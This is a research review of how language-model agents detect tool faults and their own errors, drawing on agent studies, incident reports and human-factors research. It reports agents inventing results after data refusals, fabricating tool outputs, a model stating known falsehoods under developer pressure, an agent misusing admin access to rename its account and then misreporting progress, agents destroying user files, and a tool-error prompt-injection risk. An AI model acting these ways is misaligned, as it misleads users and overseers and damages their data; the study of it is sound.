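Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers were less common in runs where the agent kept retrying a broken call. They looked at faults that no retry could fix and counted how often each agent repeated a call that had visibly failed. False answers ended 20.7% of the runs with at most one retry, but only 7.0% of the runs with three or more. Most runs with many retries ended in an honest failure. These results give little support to the idea that agents make up answers because repeated retries have failed.

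Runs with at most one retry produced about 94% of the false answers, but this doesn't mean that retrying protects against them. These runs also made up 86% of all the runs in this comparison. Partial data causes no visible error, so runs with partial data nearly always fall in this low-retry group and raise its rate of false answers. For permission and login errors, the rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

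In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data (91%), the agent repeated the faulted call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a false answer. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it. In their test environment, a second identical call would have returned the same bad data, so the agent needed a different check, such as counting the rows.

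In both studies, telling agents to check results or admit missing data did little to help with quiet faults. Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor to their agents, but it helped least with partial data.

### Does reasoning help an agent notice?

The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning:

| | Kraishan | Kaynar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Models with extended reasoning and versions from the same family without it | The same models with and without written reasoning before each action |
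| Measure | Whether the agent's text treats the result as a problem | Whether the final answer is false |
| Result | Reasoning versions noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults | Removing the reasoning raised false answers from 17.3% to 25.6% |
| Effect on success | No clear difference in recovery | No difference in correct answers |

Kraishan's comparison can help someone choose between two versions of a model, but it can't show whether reasoning caused the difference between them. The versions can also differ in training, and those without extended reasoning could still write text between tool calls. The difference was clear for Qwen3 (16.6 points) but smaller and less certain for Claude (6.2) and DeepSeek (4.0). DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

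Kraishan's measure may also have undercounted how often the reasoning versions noticed faults. These versions changed course 10.4 points more often after a fault, even though they reported fewer problems. A model that works out in its reasoning that a value is wrong, then makes a different tool call without comment, would produce this pattern unless the judge also saw the reasoning. Kraishan favors a different explanation, that extended reasoning helps a model think of alternative actions more than it helps the model check results.

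Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with and without written reasoning, so they can attribute the increase in false answers to removing it. False answers rose in all four models, and with partial data they rose from 38% to 52%. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the extra false answers came from runs that would otherwise have been honest failures.

They suggest that writing gives the agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete. That can't be the whole explanation, because false answers also became more common after faults with an explicit error message, which agents rarely overlook. Writing may also make an agent more likely to admit that it doesn't have the data.

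The results are compatible if some written reasoning is better than none but extended reasoning adds little. Developers have good reason to let an agent write between tool calls, but these studies provide no grounds for expecting the reasoning version of a model to catch more bad results.

### Where the error message appears

Woo and colleagues showed in November 2026 that how an agent responds to an error it has noticed depends partly on where the error appears in the conversation. Their first study used 60 invented scenarios in which a tool, such as a flight-status lookup, failed. The right response was to retry after a temporary error, correct the call if it contained a fixable mistake, and stop after a permanent refusal.

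Agents normally receive an error as the tool's output. In the alternative version, a program deleted the failed call and described the failure in a note at the end of the user's message. Each version came with or without a sentence of guidance, such as that the failure was temporary and a retry should work. The table gives the share of correct next actions for three of the eight models, with 60 conversations per figure:

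| Model | Error | Tool output | Tool output with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Permanent | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Temporary | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

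When the error appeared in its normal place, neither small model seems to have distinguished temporary errors from permanent ones. Qwen3-8B never repeated a call and Llama 3.1 8B nearly always did, so each scored almost perfectly on one kind of error and almost zero on the other. On a test that used only timeouts, Llama 3.1 8B would have appeared excellent at recovery.

Stronger wording didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, which never stopped in 60 attempts with a note telling it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the program kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new user message after it. Format also mattered for Llama 3.3 70B, which stopped correctly 95% of the time with the normal error, 2% after the program deleted the failed call, and 100% with the new message.

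Keeping the failed call and adding a message also helped in real coding sessions. At 30 moments taken from six sessions, this raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over the normal format in both models tested, though only to 56% and 58%.

The benefit for whole tasks was less consistent. To use this method in practice, a program has to recognize an error and identify its type. On ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, the program gave correct guidance for only 30% of explicit errors. The success rate on those errors still rose by 14.2 percentage points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points with larger ones. ToolMaze counts a run with a permanent fault as a success if the agent stops, so a success doesn't always mean that the agent finished the task.

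On Kraishan's tasks, the same program made no measurable difference. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state of a long task. Moving error text into a user message also creates a security risk, because a malicious tool could put instructions in its error and the model may treat them as a user's request.

### Carrying on without the data

An explicit error can also lead to a false result if the agent continues as though it had the data it needed. Woo and colleagues tested this with Qwen Code, a coding agent that had to fetch data, write a result file and check it. In one condition, the data service refused every request. Without the added message, the agent still wrote a result file in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. It had received no data, so it must have invented those results. With the message, it reported the refusal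 in all 12 runs and never wrote a file.

Anthropic has reported similar behavior in its own models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a case study on misrepresenting tool results. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test with requests that called for a tool the model didn't have.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. Earlier models often wrote a tool call and its supposed output, as if a command or database query had run. Mythos Preview instead said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

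Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed a developer's instructions to state something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low.

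Neither fault-injection study tested a model this capable, so their rates may be too high for the newest agents. But a model that is better at noticing missing tools isn't necessarily better at noticing quiet faults. It can tell from its tool list that a tool is missing, but a truncated table may give no sign that half the rows are gone.

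## How an unnoticed mistake affects the steps after it

Suppose each step of a run has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task unless the agent catches and repairs it. If the agent never catches one, a 100-step run has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of avoiding such errors. Kraishan's agents reported a problem after 59% of wrong values and 91% of loud faults. If an agent caught and repaired 59% of its errors, 66% of 100-step runs would have no unrepaired errors. If it repaired 91%, the share would also be 91%.

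| Errors caught and repaired | Uncaught errors per step | 100-step runs that survive | 500-step runs that survive | Steps until half of runs have failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 44% | 0.56% | 57% | 6% | 124 |
| 59% | 0.41% | 66% | 13% | 169 |
| 91% | 0.09% | 91% | 64% | 770 |

The 44% row uses the rate for wrong values, corrected for false alarms. The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step avoids a fatal error with probability p, a share s of runs survives to length ln(s)/ln(p). Catching 91% of errors instead of 59% makes this length more than four times as long, because the share missed falls from 41% to 9%.

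The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that every uncaught error is fatal, and that every error noticed is fixed. None of this holds in real runs. For example, errors cluster on hard tasks. If half of the tasks have no risk and the other half have a 2% risk per step, the average risk is still 1%, but with no errors caught, 57% of 100-step runs survive instead of 37%. Some uncaught errors also do no harm, and the agent's later work corrects others.

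Assuming that an agent repairs every error it notices overstates how many runs survive. If it notices 91% of its errors but repairs only half of those, 58% of 100-step runs survive, compared with 91% if it repairs them all. One error can also lead to others, since an agent may reuse a wrong value or become more likely to make new mistakes once its history contains old ones.

### Mistakes that make new mistakes more likely

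In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

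The models also became less accurate at individual turns as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

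Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because of the length of the run. It fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals. The researchers planted the early errors, so the link between early and late mistakes can't be due to hard problems causing both, as it could be in an ordinary run.

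Larger models kept correct totals for more turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but even their accuracy fell as more errors were planted in it. Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the scaffold deleted their reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

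Gemma3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when its history was cut to fewer recent turns. In this task, the next total depends only on the last total and the new number, so cutting older turns removes old mistakes without removing anything the model needs. In other tasks, the deleted turns may hold evidence that the agent needs, like the row count in the sales run. Telling the models to recheck their totals at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models early on but filled their context windows sooner, and it barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which made mistakes in the checking itself.

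The evidence from real agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed runs and judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating mistakes, but an agent can also repeat mistakes because the task is too hard for it.

### A wrong value carried forward

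An old mistake can also do damage without causing any new ones, if the agent keeps using the wrong value. Serval (2026) studied this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. The model processed 400 records, one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had seen so far, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Serval scored the three tasks separately, over 20 runs on each of two machines.

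On the first machine, only the model's recognition of repeated codes clearly got worse. The chance of a first recognition error rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model never got the count wrong, and its errors in processing the current record showed no clear increase. The late recognition errors mostly involved codes last seen at least 150 steps earlier and new codes that the model mistook for old ones. Recognition still got worse when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, so self-conditioning can't be the whole explanation, although this check rests on just five late errors per machine.

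In a follow-up, Serval altered one line of the model's history so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. It added one correctly at each step, so it made no new mistakes by the measure Sinha and colleagues used, even though every count was wrong. When a program inserted the true count before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

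One reminder was often not enough. In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, which caused counting errors in most runs. The model received a single reminder after its first error. In 5 of the 15 runs with an error, it never returned to the true count. In 8, it held the true count for at least five steps, but it lost it again in 4 of those. With a reminder before every message, there were no counting errors in 20 runs. However, the program that wrote the reminders had access to the true count, which a real agent would have to get from a reliable source, such as a database query.

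### Evidence that agents left unused

The only sign of the altered count was a jump from one line to the next. Real tasks often provide clearer signs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) looks for them in 95 failed runs from two public datasets, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. For each run, the researchers recorded where the error that caused the failure entered, when its symptom appeared, and whether anything before the symptom contradicted the error. The symptom was the wrong final output, or the end of the run if there was no output.

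Errors usually entered early. In the dataset that supplied 88 of the runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error and its symptom was about two thirds of the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error was present before the symptom, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. In one of those 19, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

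Agents and tools flagged problems in 29 runs, and in 34 there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong belief or value. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

These figures can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that uses the evidence to repair its error will usually succeed, so its run is left out of the sample. If agents had met such evidence in 680 runs and used it to rescue 612, the other 68 could look exactly like these. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that no response worked. The workshop study of corrupted tool outputs had the opposite bias, because it started only from successful runs. A sample of failures also can't show that ignoring the evidence caused the failures,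 since agents may overlook contradictions just as often in successful runs.

The labels add some uncertainty because Claude made them, by reading each run in full and filling in a 38-field form, and the researchers had no human labels made with the same form to compare. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which is slightly different from the starting point Claude marked, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. A reader who knows that a run failed may also find a contradiction obvious when it was one line among hundreds at the time. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers labeled 20 pilot runs and then the first batches, which they had grouped by length, but its run lengths were typical of the main dataset.

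Some agents also never got a last chance to use the evidence. In 55% of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the scaffold submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

Wang and colleagues also judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to save 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

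### Errors in the history and errors in the environment

An error can be in the agent's history, in the environment or in both, and each case needs a different repair. After step 5 of the sales run, the wrong total was only in the history, so correcting it there would have been enough. After step 7 it was also in the report file, and both would have needed correcting. Otherwise the report would stay wrong, or the agent might copy the old total from its history into the file again. If a summary of the run then replaced the history and recorded the report as correct, the error would be only in the environment. Nothing in the summary would indicate the error, so the agent would have to check the report against the database to find it.

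Wang and colleagues describe a run with both kinds of error. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. While logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but would not have corrected the account name.

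*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) tests what happens when an agent's history is edited but its mistake remains in the environment. The researchers took 319 saved runs of a planning task in which an agent looks up values, such as the meal for one day of a week, and enters them in a grid. In each run, the agent had entered a wrong value. The researchers restored the grid with the error still in it, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. They then checked up to three entries that still needed a correct value, usually including the wrong one.

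| History given to the model | Entries correct at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but only the rewritten one did harm, while the other helped. A model that reads the rewritten history has no reason to revisit the entry, but this can't fully explain the harm, because the rewriting reduced accuracy more on the other entries than on that one. Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

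The note helped mainly with the entry it named, which accounted for about three quarters of the gain. In a separate collection of runs, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect, so a monitor that can only point out a mistake may help much less. The note was also a user message, while the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own action, and Woo and colleagues' results on error messages show that placement alone can matter.

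A second experiment kept the history fixed and changed the environment. The researchers stopped GPT-5.5 just after it had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They either kept the change or undid it, and showed the next model a message that the change had succeeded or failed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the task at these rates, over 1,040 attempts:

| Message in the history | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
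| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Failed | 38.5% | 45.4% |

The models performed about equally well with either true message. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. When the change had added a new row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of attempts after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The overall pattern was clear in six of eight models, and GPT-4o mini was the least affected. However, the two messages weren't perfectly matched, because only the failure message was explicit about whether any data had changed.

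An agent's history can also differ from the actual state of its environment without an experimenter's intervention. In the original runs of the planning task, agents declared themselves finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as entered. The confirmation was accurate because the tool had stored what the agent gave it, but it didn't mean that the value was right.

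These results are compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that removing old turns helps. Their task had no environment, so removing a mistake from the history eliminated it. Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits, not the automatic summaries that scaffolds make of long histories. However, a summary that lists a failed action as done would put the agent in the same position as the false report of success did.

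### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files

In July 2025, a mismatch of this kind cost a user real files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and published an account of what happened. News reports archived in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* give this sequence:

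1. Gupta asked the agent to move all the files from a folder of coding experiments into a new folder.
2. The agent ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. It failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
3. The agent moved the files. Since there was no such folder, each move gave the file the name that the folder should have had. Each file overwrote the one before it, until only one was left.
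4. The agent tried to reverse the moves and couldn't, because the other files no longer existed.
5. It told Gupta that mkdir had "likely failed silently".

It isn't clear whether the original fault produced a visible error. In Gupta's account, the agent misread a failed command, while the agent's own explanation was a guess it made after the damage. Either way, listing the folders after step 2 would have shown that the new one was missing. At that point the agent only had a false belief, and it could have fixed the problem by creating the folder. After the moves had run, it had no way to get the files back, even if it learned exactly what had gone wrong.

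An agent can also start with a false belief. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a user named Grigorev, whose coding agent was supposed to clean up duplicates of a system. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which parts were real, and the agent erased the live system. Grigorev recovered the data with help from support staff at Amazon's cloud service, and later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

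## How human operators detect their own errors

Like AI agents, pilots, nurses and plant operators have to notice their errors before the damage becomes permanent. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have measured how often people notice their own errors and what prompts them to. Some of the habits that help people could be built into an agent, but only if the findings behind them also apply to agents.

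### Situation awareness and its critics

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, gave the field its best-known account of how people keep track of a changing situation. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Limits on attention and working memory restrict how much a person can take in. Agents can fail at each level:

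- Perceiving: an agent in a simulated kitchen receives a list of objects that includes a knife, then continues to search for a knife.
- Understanding: the sales agent receives 1,000 amounts and doesn't realize that they are only half of the orders.
- Projecting: an agent knows that a payment request timed out and sends it again, without foreseeing that the customer may pay twice.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object in *Human factors and folk models* that concepts such as loss of situation awareness label a failure without explaining it. For example, investigators might say that a crew missed a warning because it lost situation awareness. If their only evidence for the loss is the missed warning, the explanation is circular and no observation could refute it. The label can also become an accusation, which practitioners have since faced in investigations and court cases.

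*Perspectives on Human Error* recounts that investigators of military air accidents in 1947 blamed the pilots, because the aircraft were flyable and other pilots flew them successfully. Fitts and Jones found a fuller explanation by studying pilots in the cockpit. Systematic factors in how pilots read the instruments and operated the controls led to misjudgments and unintended actions.

Defenders of situation awareness reply that researchers can measure it separately from performance, using behavior, physiological signals and people's own reports. For example, an experimenter could pause a flight simulator and ask the pilot for the current altitude. If such answers predict later errors, it is no longer circular to blame those errors on poor situation awareness. This is a good reply for experiments, but accident investigators rarely have a measurement from the moments before the accident.

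The same caution applies to agents. The study of belief inertia found that agents did register observations like that of the knife in the kitchen, but too weakly to change their beliefs. "Failed to perceive" would therefore be the wrong label for the kitchen agent's error, even though its text suggests it.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by how they relate to a person's intention. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, like a physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a lapse, the person forgets something, like a nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong.

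Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. A person makes a rule-based mistake by misapplying a familiar rule, applying a bad one or failing to apply a good one. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a new situation for which the person has no rule, as when a junior doctor doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need a different dose.

The sales agent's error was closest to a rule-based mistake. Fetching the rows and adding them up is normally a good method, but the agent missed the sign that this method wouldn't work here. Typing last year's dates when it meant to query this year's orders would have been a slip, and forgetting to subtract the refunds would have been a lapse.

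How a person can discover an error depends on its type. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, explain that people can notice a slip immediately by comparing what they did with what they intended. A mistake matches the intention, so they can discover it only from its result. A forgotten step may produce no visible result.

### How many errors people catch

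In an early laboratory study, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982), Allwood and Montgomery had ten people think aloud while solving two statistics problems and told ten others to check each substep after finishing it. The participants caught 25 of 56 errors while solving the problems, and the instructions to check eliminated nine. People most often caught their own errors by noticing an extreme value.

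Two later studies separated the types of error. Allwood (1984) gave statistics problems to 16 people, and Rizzo and colleagues (1987) had 16 people work with a database under two conditions. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, summarizes both. These are the shares of errors that participants caught themselves:

| Study | Slips | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
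| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allwood: statistics problems | 87% | 52% | – |
| Rizzo: database tasks of varying complexity | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Rizzo: repeated searches of the same record | 95% | 94% | 68% |

Allwood's results fit researchers' common claim that people catch their slips and miss their mistakes. In Rizzo's study, which counted lapses as slips, the gap was large only for knowledge-based mistakes in the second condition. Slips and mistakes differed more consistently in how people found them. Rizzo's participants usually recognized a slip directly, but they most often found a knowledge-based mistake because something odd made them suspicious.

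People also rely heavily on results in daily life. Sellen, in *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), examined nearly 600 errors recorded in diaries. Alexander gives figures from a 1990 account by Sellen, in which 75 people reported their errors:

| What revealed the error | Share of reported errors |
| --- | --- |
| The result | 39.5% |
| Another person | 15.6% |
| The action itself | 11.2% |
| An obstacle, such as a key that doesn't fit | 7.6% |
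| Lapses, which Sellen analyzed separately | 26.2% |

A diary contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so these figures show how people detected errors but not what fraction they detected. An outside observer can find errors that people miss. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer saw nine nurses make 93 medication errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. Projected over a year, the observed rate came to about 51,000 errors, compared with 36 filed reports. Staff updated patient records from a card without comparing the records with the physician's original orders again, so an error on the card could spread.

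Alexander also analyzed 245 errors that airline crews had reported to a confidential US database. Of the errors whose reports showed who caught them, air traffic control caught 53%, the person who made the error caught 24%, another crew member caught 19% and other ground staff caught the rest. Only 20% of the errors were slips, probably because pilots correct most slips before anything reportable happens.

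One result goes against the theory. Crew members caught half of their own knowledge-based errors but only 19% of their slips and lapses. But there were only 24 knowledge-based errors, and the database leaves out slips that pilots fixed at once and errors that ended in accidents.

### Fixation on a wrong diagnosis

The case for an outside reviewer rests largely on research into nuclear power plants. According to Blavier and colleagues, Woods found in 1984 that operators easily detected their own slips in execution but needed an outsider, a "new mind", to detect errors of diagnosis. *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on accidents, describes a 1987 synthesis of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. In those emergencies, wrong views of the plant's state were corrected mainly by other crew members who came to the situation fresh. Neither account gives counts, so it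 is hard to say how strong the pattern was.

De Keyser and Woods (1990) studied fixation, the failure to revise a diagnosis. *Behind Human Error* attributes it to several processes. An operator may not shift attention as the situation develops, may not think of another explanation, or may prefer a single cause when several are at work. Constant revision is harmful too, because an operator who turns to every new signal may never form a coherent picture.

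Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) saw something similar when 36 marine engineers handled faults in a simulated supertanker control room. According to Alexander, the engineers made 86 errors. In 26% of them, they misidentified the fault, and in another 13%, they settled on a possible cause before they fully observed the system. They tended to proceed once some of the evidence fit, without looking for contradictory evidence.

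Orasanu, who studied decision-making by airline crews, drew attention to plan continuation, in which a crew keeps to its original plan after conditions have changed. *Behind Human Error* gives the example of aircraft waiting to take off in icy weather. De-icing fluid loses its effect over time, but going back for another treatment means losing a place in the queue. In several crashes, the crew had accepted too long a delay and ice contributed to the failed takeoff. A crew can make this error while paying full attention, because each extra minute adds only a little risk, while turning back loses their place immediately.

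### Relying on automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's reports, or the absence of them, instead of checking other evidence. Mosier studied it with pilots in simulated cockpits and distinguished omission errors, in which the pilot misses a problem because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, in which the pilot follows a wrong alert or instruction even though other instruments contradict it.

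Another crew member caught the error in 21.5% of reports from highly automated aircraft, compared with 5.6% from conventional ones. Alexander had expected the opposite, because either pilot on a highly automated aircraft can enter settings without the other seeing. The types of error did not differ significantly between the two groups. Because the reports were voluntary, the percentages may partly reflect what each group of pilots chose to report.

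Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Behind Human Error* describes incidents in which an automatic system counteracted a growing problem until the system reached its limit and collapsed. Operators who missed the gradual buildup could think the trouble began with the collapse. A scaffold that retries failed calls without notifying the agent could mislead it in the same way.

### Practices that help people catch errors

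Sellen's theory gives a reason to predict a result before looking at it. As Blavier and colleagues describe the theory, people detect an error from its result only if they have an expectation, can see the effect, are watching for it, and connect the surprise with their own action. Making a prediction gives people an expectation and makes them more likely to watch for the effect. If the sales agent had first estimated that the company would have about 2,000 orders, a result of 1,000 would have looked wrong. This argument is theoretical, since none of these studies compared people who made predictions with people who didn't.

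The evidence on routine checks varies by setting. In Allwood's 1984 study, checks that people made without suspecting an error caught only 2% of execution errors and 5% of errors in method. In Alexander's flight incidents, routine checks were the most common way for crews to discover an error, accounting for 31% of the 120 cases with a known cue and 47% of the lapses. This difference may exist because cockpit procedures prescribe many of these checks and provide a value to compare with. A scheduled check is especially useful for catching a forgotten step because nothing else may prompt the person to look.

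A cross-check is a comparison that involves a second person. Pilots call out instrument readings so that a colleague can compare them, and they read instructions back to air traffic control. A pilot who has misheard an assigned altitude can't find the error by checking the altimeter, because the aircraft is at the altitude the pilot intended. The controller knows the assigned altitude and can hear the mismatch in the readback. *Behind Human Error* calls these methods robust but notes that miscommunication can still contribute to accidents.

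A fixed decision point is a time or condition, chosen in advance, at which people must reconsider the plan. It might be a maximum wait after de-icing or the moment before an irreversible action. After the explosion on Apollo 13, the flight director, Lunney, had to decide whether to close a valve that fed one of the spacecraft's fuel cells. *Behind Human Error* quotes the exchange, in which Lunney asked whether the oxygen pressure might be leveling off and repeatedly asked the controller to confirm the decision. The controller consulted his support team again before Lunney agreed. The explosion had already closed the valve, so the episode illustrates the habit of rechecking before acting but can't show that it changed the outcome.

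*Behind Human Error* suggests getting a fresh view by adding someone with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, or appointing a devil's advocate. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues in which detection by another person was infrequent, at 30%. Observers did better if they were experts and were watching when the error happened. They also found mistakes more easily than slips, the reverse of the usual pattern for people checking themselves, so an operator and a reviewer may catch different errors.

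### Where the comparison with agents holds

Several of these findings have a measured counterpart in language-model agents, though some are closer than others:

| Finding in people | Nearest result in agents | How well it matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People follow automation that is wrong | Agents gave up a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases after a wrong tool output (*ToolGate*, 2026) | Closely, though trusting a usually reliable tool can be reasonable |
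| People repeat an action when they wrongly believe they haven't done it | Claude Sonnet 5 added a database row again in 51% of attempts after a false report of failure (Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) | Closely, though the false belief came from the experimenters |
| Distraction makes people lose their place | Irrelevant text caused counting errors in most runs with Qwen3-8B (Serval, 2026) | Similar behavior, probably with a different cause |
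| People overlook omissions | Partial data led to false answers in 38% of runs with four models, the most of any fault (Kaynar and colleagues, 2026) | Partly, because the tool left something out, not the agent |
| People keep a wrong diagnosis | Agents in failed runs made new plans that kept the old false belief (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) | Weakly, because the sample had no successful runs |
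| People notice extreme values | GPT-4 and other models responded more to how many characters had changed (Sun and colleagues, 2024) | Poorly, at least for these older models |

These results include no agent catch rates that are directly comparable to the human rates for slips and mistakes. The fault-injection studies put the errors in the tools, so they don't measure how often an agent catches its own errors. An agent's errors are also harder to classify, because the difference between a slip and a mistake depends on what the agent intended, and a model's written plan doesn't always match what it does.

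Memory also works differently in people and agents. A person forgets a step because the intention is no longer in mind, and a note or checklist restores it. An agent that rereads its whole record at every step still has the instruction in front of it, but agents often fail to use contrary evidence in their record. More notes may therefore help an agent less than they would help a person. A scaffold that replaces the record with a summary is more like the hospital's medication card, because in both cases later work relies on a copy that nobody compares with the original.

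A long run can affect an agent in much the same way that fatigue affects a person, although agents don't get tired. In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2025), smaller models became less accurate as the history grew, even when the history contained no errors. A shorter history might help a model in this position, but rest wouldn't.

The largest practical difference between human operators and agents is that a developer can copy an agent. The copy can review the work at any step with one more model call, whereas a control room has to find another qualified person. But the copy has the same training and may have the same gaps in its knowledge, while a human newcomer often brings different experience. A copy that reads the full run also sees the first agent's reasoning and may accept the same wrong assumption. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues (2026), reviewers that read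 partial coding runs predicted success with AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.64. Finding a particular false belief is a different task. For that, the human research suggests using a different model and having it inspect the database or files before it reads the first agent's account.

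## Prompts and scaffolds that make an agent check itself

A developer can make an agent check its work by adding a sentence to its prompt or a loop to its scaffold. The designs differ in what triggers a check and what the agent can compare its work with. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues), Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) and CRITIC (Gou and colleagues) are three well-known designs from 2023. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues introduced a newer one, AUQ, in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

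| Design | Trigger | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check after every call | A tool result arrives | The agent judges whether the result looks right, then continues |
| Predict and compare | The agent is about to make a call | The agent writes down what it expects, makes the call and compares |
| Reflexion | An attempt at the whole task fails | The agent writes a note on what went wrong and starts again with the note in its prompt |
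| Self-Refine | The model finishes a draft | The model criticizes the draft, revises it and repeats |
| CRITIC | The model finishes a draft | The model tests the draft with a tool, such as a search engine, and revises it |
| AUQ | The agent states low confidence in its next action | The agent reconsiders the action before taking it |

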